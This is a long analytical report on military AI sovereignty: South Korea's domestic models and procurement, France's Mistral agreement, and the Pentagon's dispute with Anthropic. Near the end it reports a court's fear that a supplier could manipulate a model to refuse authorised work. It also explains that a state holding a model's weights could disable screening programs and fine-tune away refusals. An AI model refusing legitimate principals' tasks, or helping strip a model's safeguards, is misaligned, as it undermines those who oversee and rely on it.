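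Naver Cloud has an interest in this too, because a cloud company is an obvious candidate to build the platform. The company that builds it could become impossible to replace unless the military owns the specifications and has people who can operate the system. The defence ministry's new site in Pangyo, near Seoul, addresses the need for such people. Soldiers there develop and test AI with companies and universities. Roh Byeong-hee, who heads the army's cooperation centre at the site, says this is giving the military the ability to run the systems itself.

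### Mistral's success before state support

In his Bizhankook column, Lee Jung-woo supports AI sovereignty and building capacity at the national level, but questions whether South Korea has the conditions from which a company like Mistral could grow. He points out that the French government did not plan Mistral. Researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in 2023, and the state opened what Lee calls a "strategic umbrella" over it only after investors and customers had recognised its ability. South Korea, by contrast, selects companies for its state-backed "independent foundation model" project.

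The dates support him on defence. Mistral was almost two years old when it signed its research memorandum with the French ministry, and the framework agreement followed nine months later, so a government that copied only the contract would skip the steps that led to it.

The contrast with South Korea is less sharp than the column suggests. Upstage was competing in international rankings with its own models, and LG says its internal assistant has been in use for three years and serves 70,000 employees. Both companies had products before selling them to the armed forces. Lee also credits French policy with some of Mistral's success, because the state invested in research and attracted foreign laboratories to Paris, where future founders gained experience. He disagrees with a policy of rapid military adoption mainly over sequence. Defence orders can help a good company grow, but they are not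 evidence of its quality if foreign competitors were never allowed to bid.

### Working with American forces

Unlike France, South Korea hosts American troops, and in a war the two countries' forces would fight under a Combined Forces Command. If greater independence in AI made it harder for those forces to share information, it could do more harm than good.

The South Korean and American armies do not need the same model to work together. Suppose a South Korean model reads drone reports and picks out a possible missile launcher. The American side needs the position, the time, the type of object and some measure of confidence, in a format that both command systems accept. Compatibility does not depend on which company trained the model, and even an American model would be incompatible if its output did not follow the agreed format.

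Problems are more likely with the information that goes into the models. The United States decides how allies may use the intelligence it shares, and it could object to a South Korean company using that material for fine-tuning, since the model might leak it. Commanders from each country would also want to know how the other had tested a system before acting on its results, especially if the result was a target. Joint standards for testing and data would help with both problems, whichever country's models the forces bought.

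The alliance also limits how much independence a domestic model can bring. South Korea flies American fighter aircraft and relies on American intelligence, so Washington would have other ways to apply pressure even if South Korea's forces used only domestic language models. The Commerce Department issued the June order over cybersecurity concerns, and it affected South Korea without being directed at it. A domestic model still helps with unintended disruptions of this kind, though it offers less protection against a serious break with the United States.

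### Wars and falling troop numbers

South Korea's push for military AI predates the French agreement. The South Korean Defense Ministry's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025) describes a meeting on 18 November 2025, seven weeks before the French announcement, at which Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back and about 30 officials reviewed existing AI policies. They reaffirmed their commitment to "defence AX", the South Korean term for converting military work to use AI. The ministry has since adopted sovereign AI as an aim and begun work towards a defence AI law, as Oh Dong-ryong (오동룡, 2026) reported in *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*.

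In March 2026 the regulatory news service MLex gave different reasons for the hurry. Yoo (2026), in *AI's battlefield rise from Ukraine to Iran driving South Korean defense overhaul*, wrote that the wars in Ukraine and Iran had shown AI speeding up both targeting and the combining of data from many sources. Officials thought AI might become a deterrent comparable to nuclear weapons. South Korea's ageing population leaves it with fewer troops to face North Korea, so it has a strong reason to use software for work that once needed people. Yoo says the country felt "vindicated" by these wars, which implies that its policy was already in place.

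These causes explain the demand for military AI better than the demand for domestic military AI. A shortage of soldiers is a reason to automate, whether the software is foreign or domestic. Faster targeting and data fusion also do not depend mainly on the language models that Mistral and Upstage are known for. France set a precedent by letting South Korean writers point to another American ally that had chosen its own company. This precedent was probably a minor cause, and the Anthropic order gave those writers a more forceful example within months.

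### Seoul's dealings with Mistral

Mistral was trying to sell to South Koreans while they discussed how to follow the French example. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, came to Seoul with President Emmanuel Macron in April 2026 and asked for a meeting with the National AI Strategy Committee, which advises the South Korean president. On 3 April he met the committee's vice chair, Lim Moon-young, and the presidential secretary for AI, Ha Jung-woo. DigitalToday reports that the two sides agreed that sovereign AI was central to a country's competitiveness. Lim told Mensch that South Korea was building its own foundation model and said Mistral's emphasis on efficiency and openness fully matched South Korean strategy. Mensch praised the government's goal of becoming one of the world's top three AI powers and talked about doing business together.

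Both sides could agree on the phrase but want different things from it. Lim was describing a South Korean model, while Mensch had a French one to offer. According to the report, there were hopes of combining the French model with South Korean chips for sale in Asia and Europe.

Mensch met a vice minister of science, Ryu Je-myung, in Paris on 29 May, and by mid-June Mistral was advertising for a senior "AI deployment strategist" in Seoul. According to The Asia Business Daily's *"Europe's OpenAI" Lands in Korea*, the job involves selling to companies, advising them on adopting AI and supporting them after the sale. Mistral had no branch in Asia at the time and was treating Seoul and Singapore as its first bases there. Mensch had also met the head of Samsung's chip division, whose parent group has invested in Mistral, and the head of Upstage, who claimed in July to be overtaking him.

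Neither DigitalToday nor The Asia Business Daily mentions the armed forces as a possible customer. Separately, the two countries were strengthening their military ties. Ahn and his French counterpart, Catherine Vautrin, discussed defence-industry cooperation in Seoul on the day of Mensch's meeting, according to the South Korean Defense Ministry's *Strengthening Complementary Cooperation in Defense and Defense Industry* (2026). President Lee Jae-myung's state visit to France in September produced 16 memoranda, cooperation on AI and a revised agreement on protecting military secrets, as Sim, Han and Kim (심, 한, 김, 2026) reported in *한-프랑스 'MOU 16건' 군사안보·AI·원전 밀착*. Such an agreement would be useful if French engineers had to handle South Korean defence data.

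At an AI summit in India in February, Mensch said that anyone who runs AI should have their hands "on the on/off switch", a remark Lee Jung-woo quotes. By that standard, whether a Mistral model would count as sovereign in South Korean hands depends more on where the model runs than on where its developers live. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who outside the forces could stop it at once | What the forces would still depend on |
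|---|---|---|
| Foreign model on the supplier's computers | The supplier, or its government by order | The supplier for everything |
| Foreign weights on a closed network | Nobody | The licence, and the foreign developer for new versions |
| Domestic model on a closed network that only its maker can maintain | Nobody | The maker's survival and support |
| Domestic model on a closed network that the forces can run and change | Nobody | Their own skilled staff, and imported processors |

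A Mistral model on a closed South Korean network would belong in the second row. The forces could keep it running without French consent. If the licence allowed changes, as Mistral's more permissive ones do, they could also fine-tune it. The current version would then come close to the strict definition of sovereign AI, but future versions would not, because France or Mistral could decide not to supply them. Bae takes sovereignty to mean having an AI of one's own, and even the current version of a French model would not meet that definition.

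Jang Yu-mi (장유미, 2026), in *미·중 AI 패권 틈새 노린 코히어·미스트랄AI*, describes Mistral and Cohere as a third source of models for governments that want to rely less on the United States and China. RSIS lists becoming an alternative supplier of technology among the aims of France's military AI policy. For Seoul, buying from Mistral would spread the risk, since Washington and Paris are unlikely to cut off supplies at the same time. It would also make South Korea dependent on another state, though one it had chosen.

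## How South Korea is putting domestic models into its armed forces

South Korea's defence ministry plans to build its military models on civilian ones from the independent foundation model project, a competition that the science ministry runs. Koreans usually call it "Dokpamo" for short. The science ministry chose the first five teams in August 2025, four months before France notified Mistral of its contract. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI led the teams. The state lends them processors, and the science ministry drops the weakest after each round.

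Teams must train their own weights for a model to count as "independent". In January 2026, a week after the French announcement, the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver Cloud's entry handled images with weights from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the ministry ruled that this was not independent enough. Sovereign AI in the strict sense does not need such a rule, but its main benefit is that South Korea keeps people who know how to train a large model from scratch.

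Motif Technologies later joined as a fourth team. The ministry dropped it after one round, on 18 August 2026, and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, as Ahn Se-jun (안세준, 2026) reported in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지*. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user reviews for 25.

The four teams' scores were close. SK Telecom scored 70.6, Upstage 69.9 and LG 69.0, according to Ahn's *'독파모 평가 1위' 이어 '모두의 AI'까지* (2026). The teams' average marks in the three parts add up to 68.9, so Motif must have scored about 66. In Jung Hyun-jung's *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락* (정현정, 2026), the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, explained that Motif had done very well on global benchmarks but poorly on usability. The best and worst teams were 5 points apart in the user reviews, more than the roughly 3 points between Motif and LG overall.

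In *독파모 2차 나선 SKT 'A.X K2'*, Seo Hyo-bin (서효빈, 2026) reports that two hundred members of the public did the user testing over four days. Their opinions are useful for a public chatbot, but an army can learn little from them about a model on a closed network. Some of the changes that academics and businesspeople want for the third round would help a military buyer more. In Seo's *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게* (2026), Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University asks for measurements of response time, running cost and how well a model works with other software. Park Seung-hee, an executive at a data company, wants the evaluators to record exactly which version and system they tested, so that others can repeat the test.

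### Adapting civilian models

Jeon Jun-beom, who heads AI planning at the defence ministry, set out the ministry's position on 15 July 2026, at the seminar where Upstage's Kim Sunghoon criticised specialised models. Jeon said a very large model would need more processors, data and money than the ministry could provide. Nam Hyuk-woo of ZDNet Korea reported that Jeon thought it more realistic to take a good civilian model, fine-tune it and add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

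In a RAG system, a search program finds relevant passages in a store of documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. The model's weights stay the same, so the forces can correct a document or replace the model without new training. The search program can also leave out documents that the user isn't cleared to read. Fine-tuning can't restrict access this way, because anything the model has memorised is available to everyone who uses it.

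Choi Yong-hwan, a technical adviser at the arms maker LIG D&A, went further than Jeon. Choi said that all the data in South Korea would not be enough to make a foundation model for defence, and that it was unrealistic to sign a new contract and fine-tune again every three months, each time new models appeared. Choi thought arms companies should put military data into a form that any strong general model can use. LIG D&A could sell that work, but the advice would be sound whoever gave it.

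On 2 September Jeon presented a fuller plan, which Kim Dong-won reported. The ministry will develop its models in three stages, starting from a model made in the independent foundation model project:

1. A general defence model learns from public military data.
2. An administrative model also learns from data that is not public, and helps with office work and support services.
3. A battlefield model learns from secret data, helps commanders make decisions and becomes part of weapon systems.

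In both its July and September announcements, the ministry planned to start from a model that a company had already trained, even though it rejected a large model of its own in July and promised a battlefield model in September. The main change was in the choice of model. In July Jeon had spoken of good civilian models in general, while the September plan specifies the independent project, which had three teams left.

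The ministry also wants a common operating system for defence AI, so that the services stop building separate infrastructure and duplicating each other's work. It would connect processors, data, models and applications, and check every request for access, even from inside the network. Shared modules would analyse images of targets, help draw up situation maps and recommend courses of action. Jeon hopes the work will produce a "Korean Palantir", a reference to the American company whose software combines data for armed forces and intelligence agencies.

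Jeon presented all this as a plan, though parts of it had already begun. The ministry had chosen 20 projects for fast trials in combat support, saving manpower, administration and cybersecurity. It also planned to open five centres in 2026 where companies could work with military data on secure computers. The first, in Pangyo, was due to open on 17 September, but Kim Dong-won's December article gives October as the opening month.

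South Korea's Defense Ministry planned these centres and trials independently of the French example, listing both among its short-term projects after its review meeting in November 2025. Its longer-term aims already included an "AI combat staff" to assist commanders. In December 2025 it also selected 150 important datasets, such as records of command exercises and coastal surveillance, for AI training.

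The planned defence AI law has not yet passed. Oh Dong-ryong described it as part of an effort to make military AI trustworthy. Jeon had given a more practical reason in July, saying that an AI law and a separate law on acquiring advanced weapons would simplify procedures.

### SK Telecom's compressed model

The science ministry, the defence ministry and the telecommunications company SK Telecom signed a memorandum of understanding on 14 May 2026. W.Media's *South Korea's Defense Ministry signs MoU with SK Telecom to use AI* (2026), which draws on SK Telecom's press release, describes it as the project's first application in defence. Such a memorandum states the parties' intentions, and the accounts of this one mention no purchase.

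SK Telecom starts with a finished general model, which at the time was A.X K1, with 519 billion parameters, according to Telecompaper's *SKT releases 688 Bn-parameter AI model for industrial and consumer use*. The state supplies the processors. The government had chosen the defence model as one of the national AI projects that receive them, and the defence ministry was to give SK Telecom access to its share in the second quarter. DigitalToday reported that the company would use them to develop a lighter model for testing in defence and improve it over time with further training. The memorandum also covers collecting and using open defence data.

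The model has to be lighter because it needs so much memory. Its 519 billion weights take up about 1,040 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. Engineers can reduce this through quantisation, which keeps the same number of weights but rounds each one so that it needs fewer bits. The model takes up about 520 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight and about 260 at 4 bits, though the weights become less exact.

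Ahn Se-jun (안세준, 2026) reported in *SKT 독파모 개발 총괄* that by 4 August SK Telecom had given the ministry three quantised versions of A.X K1 and hoped to supply its successor, A.X K2. Ahn does not give the versions' sizes or say which units have them. Kim Tae-yoon, SK Telecom's head of model development, said defence customers would run its models on their own closed systems and that no secret data would leave. The company has gone beyond the memorandum by handing over working models, but this is not yet evidence that soldiers use them.

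A week later the company published a compressed A.X K2 that anyone may download. It runs on four of Nvidia's B200 processors instead of eight, according to Seo Hyo-bin's *SKT, 'A.X K2' 경량화 모델 무료 배포* (2026). A headquarters would need half the hardware, but that hardware would still belong in a data centre rather than a vehicle. Choi of LIG D&A recommended a large central model and small ones on equipment in the field. Quantising A.X K1 could provide the central model, but the field equipment would need a model with far fewer weights.

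This route could fail in several ways. Rounding might do little harm to ordinary Korean prose but make the model confuse two similar part numbers in a maintenance report, and a general benchmark would probably not reveal that error. Public defence data may also contain too few of the abbreviations and form layouts that soldiers use every day. Even a successful test would not lead to regular use unless the ministry had a budget and a contract ready.

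The model can also become outdated before anyone finishes testing it. When SK Telecom disclosed that it had delivered A.X K1, it had already released the technical report on A.X K2, which scored 32.2 percentage points higher on average across 14 benchmarks. The ministry will have to either switch models and repeat its tests or adapt a model that its supplier has replaced. SK Telecom might also lose a later round of the project and, as a result, lose the use of the state's processors.

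### Naver Cloud's half-finished model

Naver Cloud proposed another approach on 18 September 2026, at a seminar in Seoul for officials from the defence ministry, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the services. The company would first train a "half-finished" model in an open environment, using public data and unclassified military data. It would then move the model, the development tools and some of its engineers into the closed defence network to finish the training with classified data. Choi Hyo-kyung of iNews24 reported the proposal.

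For vehicle maintenance, the model could be trained during the open stage on the vocabulary of published manuals and unclassified reports. Inside the network, it would be trained on fault records that show how many tanks each brigade has out of action. Those records would be valuable to an enemy, so they should not go to a company's data centre, but a model trained without them may be poor at identifying urgent faults. Yu Kyung-bum, who runs Naver Cloud's defence business, argued that companies without access to real data have to rely on artificial or foreign data, which can make their systems less effective and less safe in the field.

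The proposal sorts data much as the defence ministry's three-stage plan does. Naver Cloud would sensibly start with logistics, training and administration, where data already exists and the forces can measure the results.

The second stage is difficult because it needs powerful processors inside the closed network, which Jeon had named as one of the ministry's main constraints. In July the ministry and a state IT agency published a draft specification for a platform on which the forces could train and run AI with data up to the level of military secrets. The project has a budget of about 21.4 billion won (roughly €13 million) and is due to take 15 months from contract signing, Kang Seong-jeon of ETNews reported. A draft specification comes before the call for bids, so the platform is very unlikely to be complete before late 2027.

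Naver Cloud also could not take the finished weights of a model trained on secrets back to its own laboratory to improve them. Whenever it produced a better half-finished model, the engineers would have to repeat the secret stage of training, which is the repeated fine-tuning that Choi of LIG D&A called unrealistic. A model trained on secrets from several departments might also reveal one department's secrets to another, so the ministry would need separate models for different levels of clearance or would have to keep the most sensitive facts in a RAG store.

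Yu also recommended that the forces pay for continuous improvement by subscription instead of buying a system once. That suits a technology that changes every few months, but it would also give Naver Cloud a steady income. With the company's engineers also working inside the network, the forces could find it very hard to change supplier. Kim Pil-su, another Naver Cloud executive, warned against that kind of dependence in December. Yu's proposal is compatible with Kim's warning only if the subscription contract lets the forces keep the trained weights and hand the work to another supplier.

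### Losers of the competition, winners of defence work

Naver Cloud was eliminated in January, but it is involved in a project to build a very large AI model into the armed forces' command and control systems, the software and communications commanders use to see a situation and direct forces. The goal is to link the army, navy and air force more closely.

Two groups of companies competed for the work. LIG D&A led one, which included Samsung SDS and SK Telecom, and Hanwha Systems led the other, which included Naver Cloud, according to Kang Seong-jeon (강성전, 2026), in *'국방 특화 LLM' 사업 승자는*. Hanwha's group became the preferred bidder around the end of July. Kang (2026) reported in *242억원 '국방 특화 LLM' 사업 한화·네이버클라우드 컨소시엄 우협 선정* that the project was then worth 24.2 billion won (roughly €15 million) over 42 months, from September 2026 to February 2030.

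Hanwha announced on 1 December that it had signed the main contract. The system will combine scattered battlefield information to help commanders judge a situation and plan operations, according to Ryu Eun-ju (류은주, 2026) in *한화시스템, 전장 판단 돕는 국방 특화 AI 개발*. The contract is a firmer commitment than SK Telecom's memorandum, but it pays for research and development, and the forces will not have the finished system before 2030.

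The defence ministry may end up with two families of domestic model. Its September plan starts from the independent project, where SK Telecom came first in the second round, while the command project has Naver Cloud as a partner. Naver Cloud has its own models, HyperCLOVA X, and in June it already wanted to use them to support command decisions, as Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reported in *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector*. Having two suppliers would give the ministry some protection if one failed, but the common operating system would have to work with both, and the ministry might pay twice to train models on the same military vocabulary.

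NC AI, the other company to lose in January, has also found military work. The Agency for Defense Development, a state research body, selected it and the manufacturer Hyundai Rotem for a project on robots for future battlefields. NC AI will lead work on a world model, which predicts how physical surroundings will change and lets engineers train robots in simulation before testing them outdoors. Skill at summarizing text matters little for this work, so a poor result in a contest of language models was not necessarily a reason to reject the company.

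Naver, Naver Cloud and the aircraft maker KAI agreed on 6 July to develop a foundation model for the defence industry together, according to Choi Ho (최호, 2026) in *네이버·KAI, 방산 AI 파운데이션 모델 개발 협력*. They hope to sell the model once it is developed. The agreement is between companies and does not commit the armed forces to using the model.

The table gives the status of the main projects in early December 2026. None of the reports on them describes a system that units already use in their ordinary work.

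| Project | Latest step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom's lighter model | Three versions of A.X K1 delivered by August | Memorandum, with models supplied for testing |
| Joint Chiefs' comparison of language models | Under way in July | Test |
| Fast trials of civilian AI | 20 projects chosen by September | Test |
| Platform for training on secret data | Draft specification in July | Planned purchase |
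| Three-stage defence models and common operating system | Presented in September | Plan |
| Naver Cloud's half-finished model | Presented in September | Proposal |
| Naver and KAI's defence industry model | Signed in July | Agreement between companies |
| NC AI and Hyundai Rotem's robot simulator | Companies selected by June | Research and development |
| Hanwha and Naver Cloud's command AI | Main contract announced in December | Research and development contract |

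### Scattered data

Officials and companies agree on the main obstacles, most of which a better model would not remove. The armed forces keep data separately for each computer system, so records from different systems often do not match. Lee Na-yeon reported that Choi Byung-wook, a specialist at SK Telecom, told a seminar the company hosted in August that people sometimes find these mismatches when they try to use the data.

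If one army database identifies a lorry by its registration number and another by its chassis number, a model that reads both could count one lorry as two. Choi wants the forces to create an ontology, a shared description of what each kind of record means and how it relates to others. A program could use it to match both numbers to the same vehicle. This work is slow and needs people who know the old systems, but the forces would have to do most of it only once. Much battlefield data is even harder to use, because it consists of satellite images and intercepted signals that a language model cannot read directly.

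Companies also have trouble finding out what data exists. The ministry plans a catalogue listing what data the forces hold, where it is and how companies may use it. Jeon does not want to give every company access to all of it. The ministry is considering giving some data directly to firms with strong security, while others would have to work in a controlled place such as the Pangyo centre. This would protect secrets, but it could favour large companies, which can afford better security.

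### Slow purchases and small budgets

The usual way of buying weapons suits equipment that changes little for years. Lee Sang-hyeok, who is responsible for developing battlefield systems at the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the July seminar that his organisation was setting up a generative AI platform and testing which language models suited which functions. But he said AI could not easily run on the current command system, and adding a single function took months.

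About four months passed between the choice of preferred bidder and the announcement of Hanwha's signed contract. If Choi Yong-hwan is right that a new generation of models appears every three months, that was long enough for one to appear, and 14 would appear during the project's 42 months. The contract will only produce an up-to-date system if Hanwha and Naver Cloud can replace the model during the project without negotiating a new project each time.

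Budget rules also cause delays. Choi Byung-wook gave the example of a project whose infrastructure alone would cost at least 3 billion won, while the request form capped the total at 1 billion. An official could request a system too small to work, split the project into several requests that may not all succeed, or wait. Splitting projects would also tend to produce the separate systems that the ministry now wants to connect.

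Larger sums have also been hard to obtain. Ha Yun-cheol, an executive at Hanwha Systems, recalled that planners of a defence AI data centre struggled in 2025 to justify the cost of the many processors it needed. Money may become less scarce, since the defence AI budget for 2027 is 361 billion won, according to Yoo Seon-hee (유선희, 2026), in *네이버는 지휘통제, SKT는 특화 LLM*. The command project costs an average of about 6.9 billion won a year, or 2% of that budget. The size of the budget therefore seems to constrain officials less than the rules on how they can spend it.

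The government is looking at those rules. Son Dae-kwon, a former head of the army's logistics command, said in August that officials were considering a more flexible ceiling for AI projects. A meeting with the deputy prime minister for the economy was due around October. Jeon wants a flexible contract similar to one that American agencies use outside their normal purchasing rules. Both changes would make it easier to pay for a model that needs regular updates, but also to keep paying a supplier whose product had stopped improving.

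Shin Sang-woo, an army officer who works with the National AI Strategy Committee, instead stressed that the military needs enough expertise of its own to lead an AI project from beginning to end, even when companies supply the technology. France created AMIAD partly for this purpose. South Korea is trying to build the same skills through centres such as Pangyo.

### Using the third-round models at once

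The independent project's next models may show whether this process has become faster. Edaily's *내년 독파모 3차 모델 나오면 국방에 즉시 적용해야* (2026) reported on 13 November a call to apply the third-round models to defence as soon as they appear in 2027. The proposal was to speed up further training and tuning for military operations and administration so that soldiers could use the models in their work. It matches the direction of the ministry's September plan but would move faster.

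Part of this could realistically be done "at once". If a closed network had suitable processors, the forces could copy a new general model to it and try the model on unclassified office work within weeks. They could also prepare test documents in advance, such as scanned maintenance reports with correct summaries, and run every new model on them. The results would show whether the third-round model was better at the army's work than the one it already had.

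It would be unwise to treat the battlefield model the same way, because a wrong recommendation during an operation can get people killed, while a poor summary of a maintenance report wastes an officer's time. The ministry would need to train the model on secret data, test it in exercises and find out how it fails when information is missing or false. Using a newer original model would not make it safe to skip any of these steps.

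The competition's timetable is another reason for caution. As of July, the science ministry planned to choose the final two teams at the end of 2026. If the defence ministry commits to one company's model before the last round, it could back a team that then loses state support. It can avoid most of that risk by waiting for the third-round results before choosing a supplier.

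## Comparison with American military AI contracts

France has a framework agreement with one supplier of language models, and South Korea's defence ministry has not yet chosen one. The American defence department began with four suppliers. On 14 July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling" (CDAO, 2025).

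The Pentagon may pay each company much less than the ceiling on its award. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reports that the contracts last two years. The four companies together could therefore earn at most an average of $400 million a year, or $800 million in total. Even one company's ceiling, roughly €170 million, is more than the €130 million that came with the French ministry's AI strategy in 2024. The awards cannot be compared directly with Mistral's agreement because France has not published its value.

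The two governments also bought different things. CDAO wanted the companies to help it develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps, such as searching a database, comparing the results and drafting a report. Bowden's headline calls the products prototypes, and an award of this kind would suit a command that needs a system nobody sells yet. The French agreement works more like a catalogue. An officer who wants a tool for summarising maintenance reports could order one from Mistral if the company sells it. American staff got general-purpose models through other channels. CDAO mentioned an army workspace on the Ask Sage platform, and models built into data platforms such as Palantir's Maven.

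### From four suppliers to eight

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX had absorbed xAI by then, so the list included three of the original four suppliers, all but Anthropic. The Pentagon may have added other companies since.

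The Pentagon's eight suppliers do not all offer models that could replace one another. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly sell cloud computing and software, and NVIDIA is best known for processors. If OpenAI's model became unavailable, Oracle could not simply replace it with one of its own.

The first four awards protected the Pentagon less against dependence on a single supplier than they seemed to. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was presumably referring to classified systems, where Anthropic had been the first of the leading developers to install its models. The other three companies' contracts did not by themselves put their models on secret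 networks or connect them to the software there.

Michael argued that the forces need several models because the leading one changes every month. The same argument would apply to France if its ministry bought language models only from Mistral, but the framework agreement does not appear to require that. A second French supplier would help in a crisis only if its model were already installed and tested.

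### Where the models run and who adapts them

The May agreements cover networks that the Pentagon labels Impact Levels 6 and 7, according to a July letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Level 6 is for data classified up to secret, and Level 7 is for more sensitive material. The levels determine what data a system may hold, but not who owns the computers or has the model's weights. OpenAI and Google don't share the weights of their most capable models, so their own staff or a cloud company probably install and update those models, even on a secret network.

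Mistral's promise to use "France's own infrastructure" refers to the computers, not to how the data is classified. It suggests more physical control over those computers than the American announcements do.

A secure system can make a good model much less useful. One American official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, where users could not connect a model to other programs, build agents or use the model inside an inbox. This is one person's estimate, and access may vary, since Pentagon staff were training sailors to build agents that summer. But the official's complaint resembles one in South Korea, that data and networks delay the forces more than models do, and French staff could have the same problem with a Mistral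 model on their internal network.

In both France and the United States, the supplier does at least some of the work of adapting models. Mistral said it would fine-tune its models on defence data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company had provided custom models to American national security customers. It is unclear whether either government's engineers may retrain a model without the supplier's agreement.

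### What Anthropic refused

Amodei published that statement on 26 February 2026, during a dispute over mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which he described as weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved. Anthropic's Pentagon contracts had never covered either use. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had given the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to drop both exclusions, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*.

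The Pentagon maintained that it must be able to use defence software for "all lawful purposes". An elected government answers to Congress and the courts for how it fights, and a commander who relies on a model does not want its maker to decide during an operation whether a task is acceptable. Amodei accepted part of this, writing that the department makes military decisions rather than private companies, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

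He argued for excluding surveillance because the law had not caught up with the technology. The American government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued for excluding fully autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough. He did not rule them out permanently, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability but the department had not accepted.

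A more capable model would therefore weaken Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons and strengthen his objection to surveillance. The two sides could in principle have settled the weapons dispute by agreeing on a test that a model must pass. On surveillance, they disagreed about whether the law gives enough protection. "Lawful" is also a weaker limit in secret work, because government lawyers decide what it means and the people affected may never learn of the decision.

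According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to remove Anthropic's models from its systems, to label the company a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force it to remove the safeguards. He called the last two threats contradictory, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats its product as essential. They are less contradictory than he suggested, because a buyer that depends heavily on a product has more reason to fear its maker.

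Anthropic did not give way, and President Donald Trump and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic had promised to help with a smooth change of supplier, but the change was slow. On 10 September, more than six months after Hegseth's deadline, Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the work elsewhere and expected to finish that month. He also said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", though he was defending a decision the Pentagon had already made.

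Trump turned the Pentagon's demand into a general policy on 5 June, when he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directs agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, Breaking Defense reported. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes the trigger for termination as a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. The memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model in military use without approval, according to Constantin's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (2026).

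These rules limit the company but not the government, which a week later ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two most advanced models. The memorandum also allows an exception for Claude Mythos, which the National Security Agency was using. If officials thought Anthropic's restrictions made all its products too dangerous, it is hard to see why they would let an intelligence agency keep using the most powerful one.

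### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation". Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, according to Popular AI (2026) in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. The Pentagon could not, however, order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

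The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data through it, and that its history concerned hostile states rather than a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

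Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued mainly that the designation punished the company for what it had said about AI safety and that the Pentagon gave it no process beforehand (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A bipartisan group of former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

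The court had apparently not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the decision on a rehearing would not settle who wins. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its work under the designation that the appeals court upheld.

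Katsas's reasoning is relevant to the wider argument about sovereignty because the Pentagon feared losing control of Anthropic's models even though the company is American and the models were running on American classified networks. The Pentagon still depended on its domestic supplier, because Anthropic continued to produce new versions and decide how they behaved.

### Whether Mistral sets limits

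In an article relating the Anthropic dispute to Europe, the Austrian outlet Trending Topics reported that Mistral would not say whether its military deals exclude mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has promised customers full control over their weapons, which suggests that the French agreement has no such limits. Mistral's silence alone does not prove this, since defence contracts are often confidential.

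Mensch and Amodei both accept that a company may refuse a customer, but they disagree about what happens after the sale. Mensch's approach gives the armed forces more certainty and suits a company that wants to sell to several governments. It also requires Mistral's judgement about a customer to hold for years, because a state keeps the model's weights even if its government changes policy or loses an election.

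Mistral would find it hard to enforce an exclusion anyway. A supplier can block a use by training the model to refuse certain requests or by adding a program that screens them. Keeping the weights on the ministry's own servers would best protect France from its supplier, but it would also let the ministry's engineers switch off the screening program and use fine-tuning to weaken the refusals. Mistral would not see the requests, so it would depend on the ministry to report a breach.

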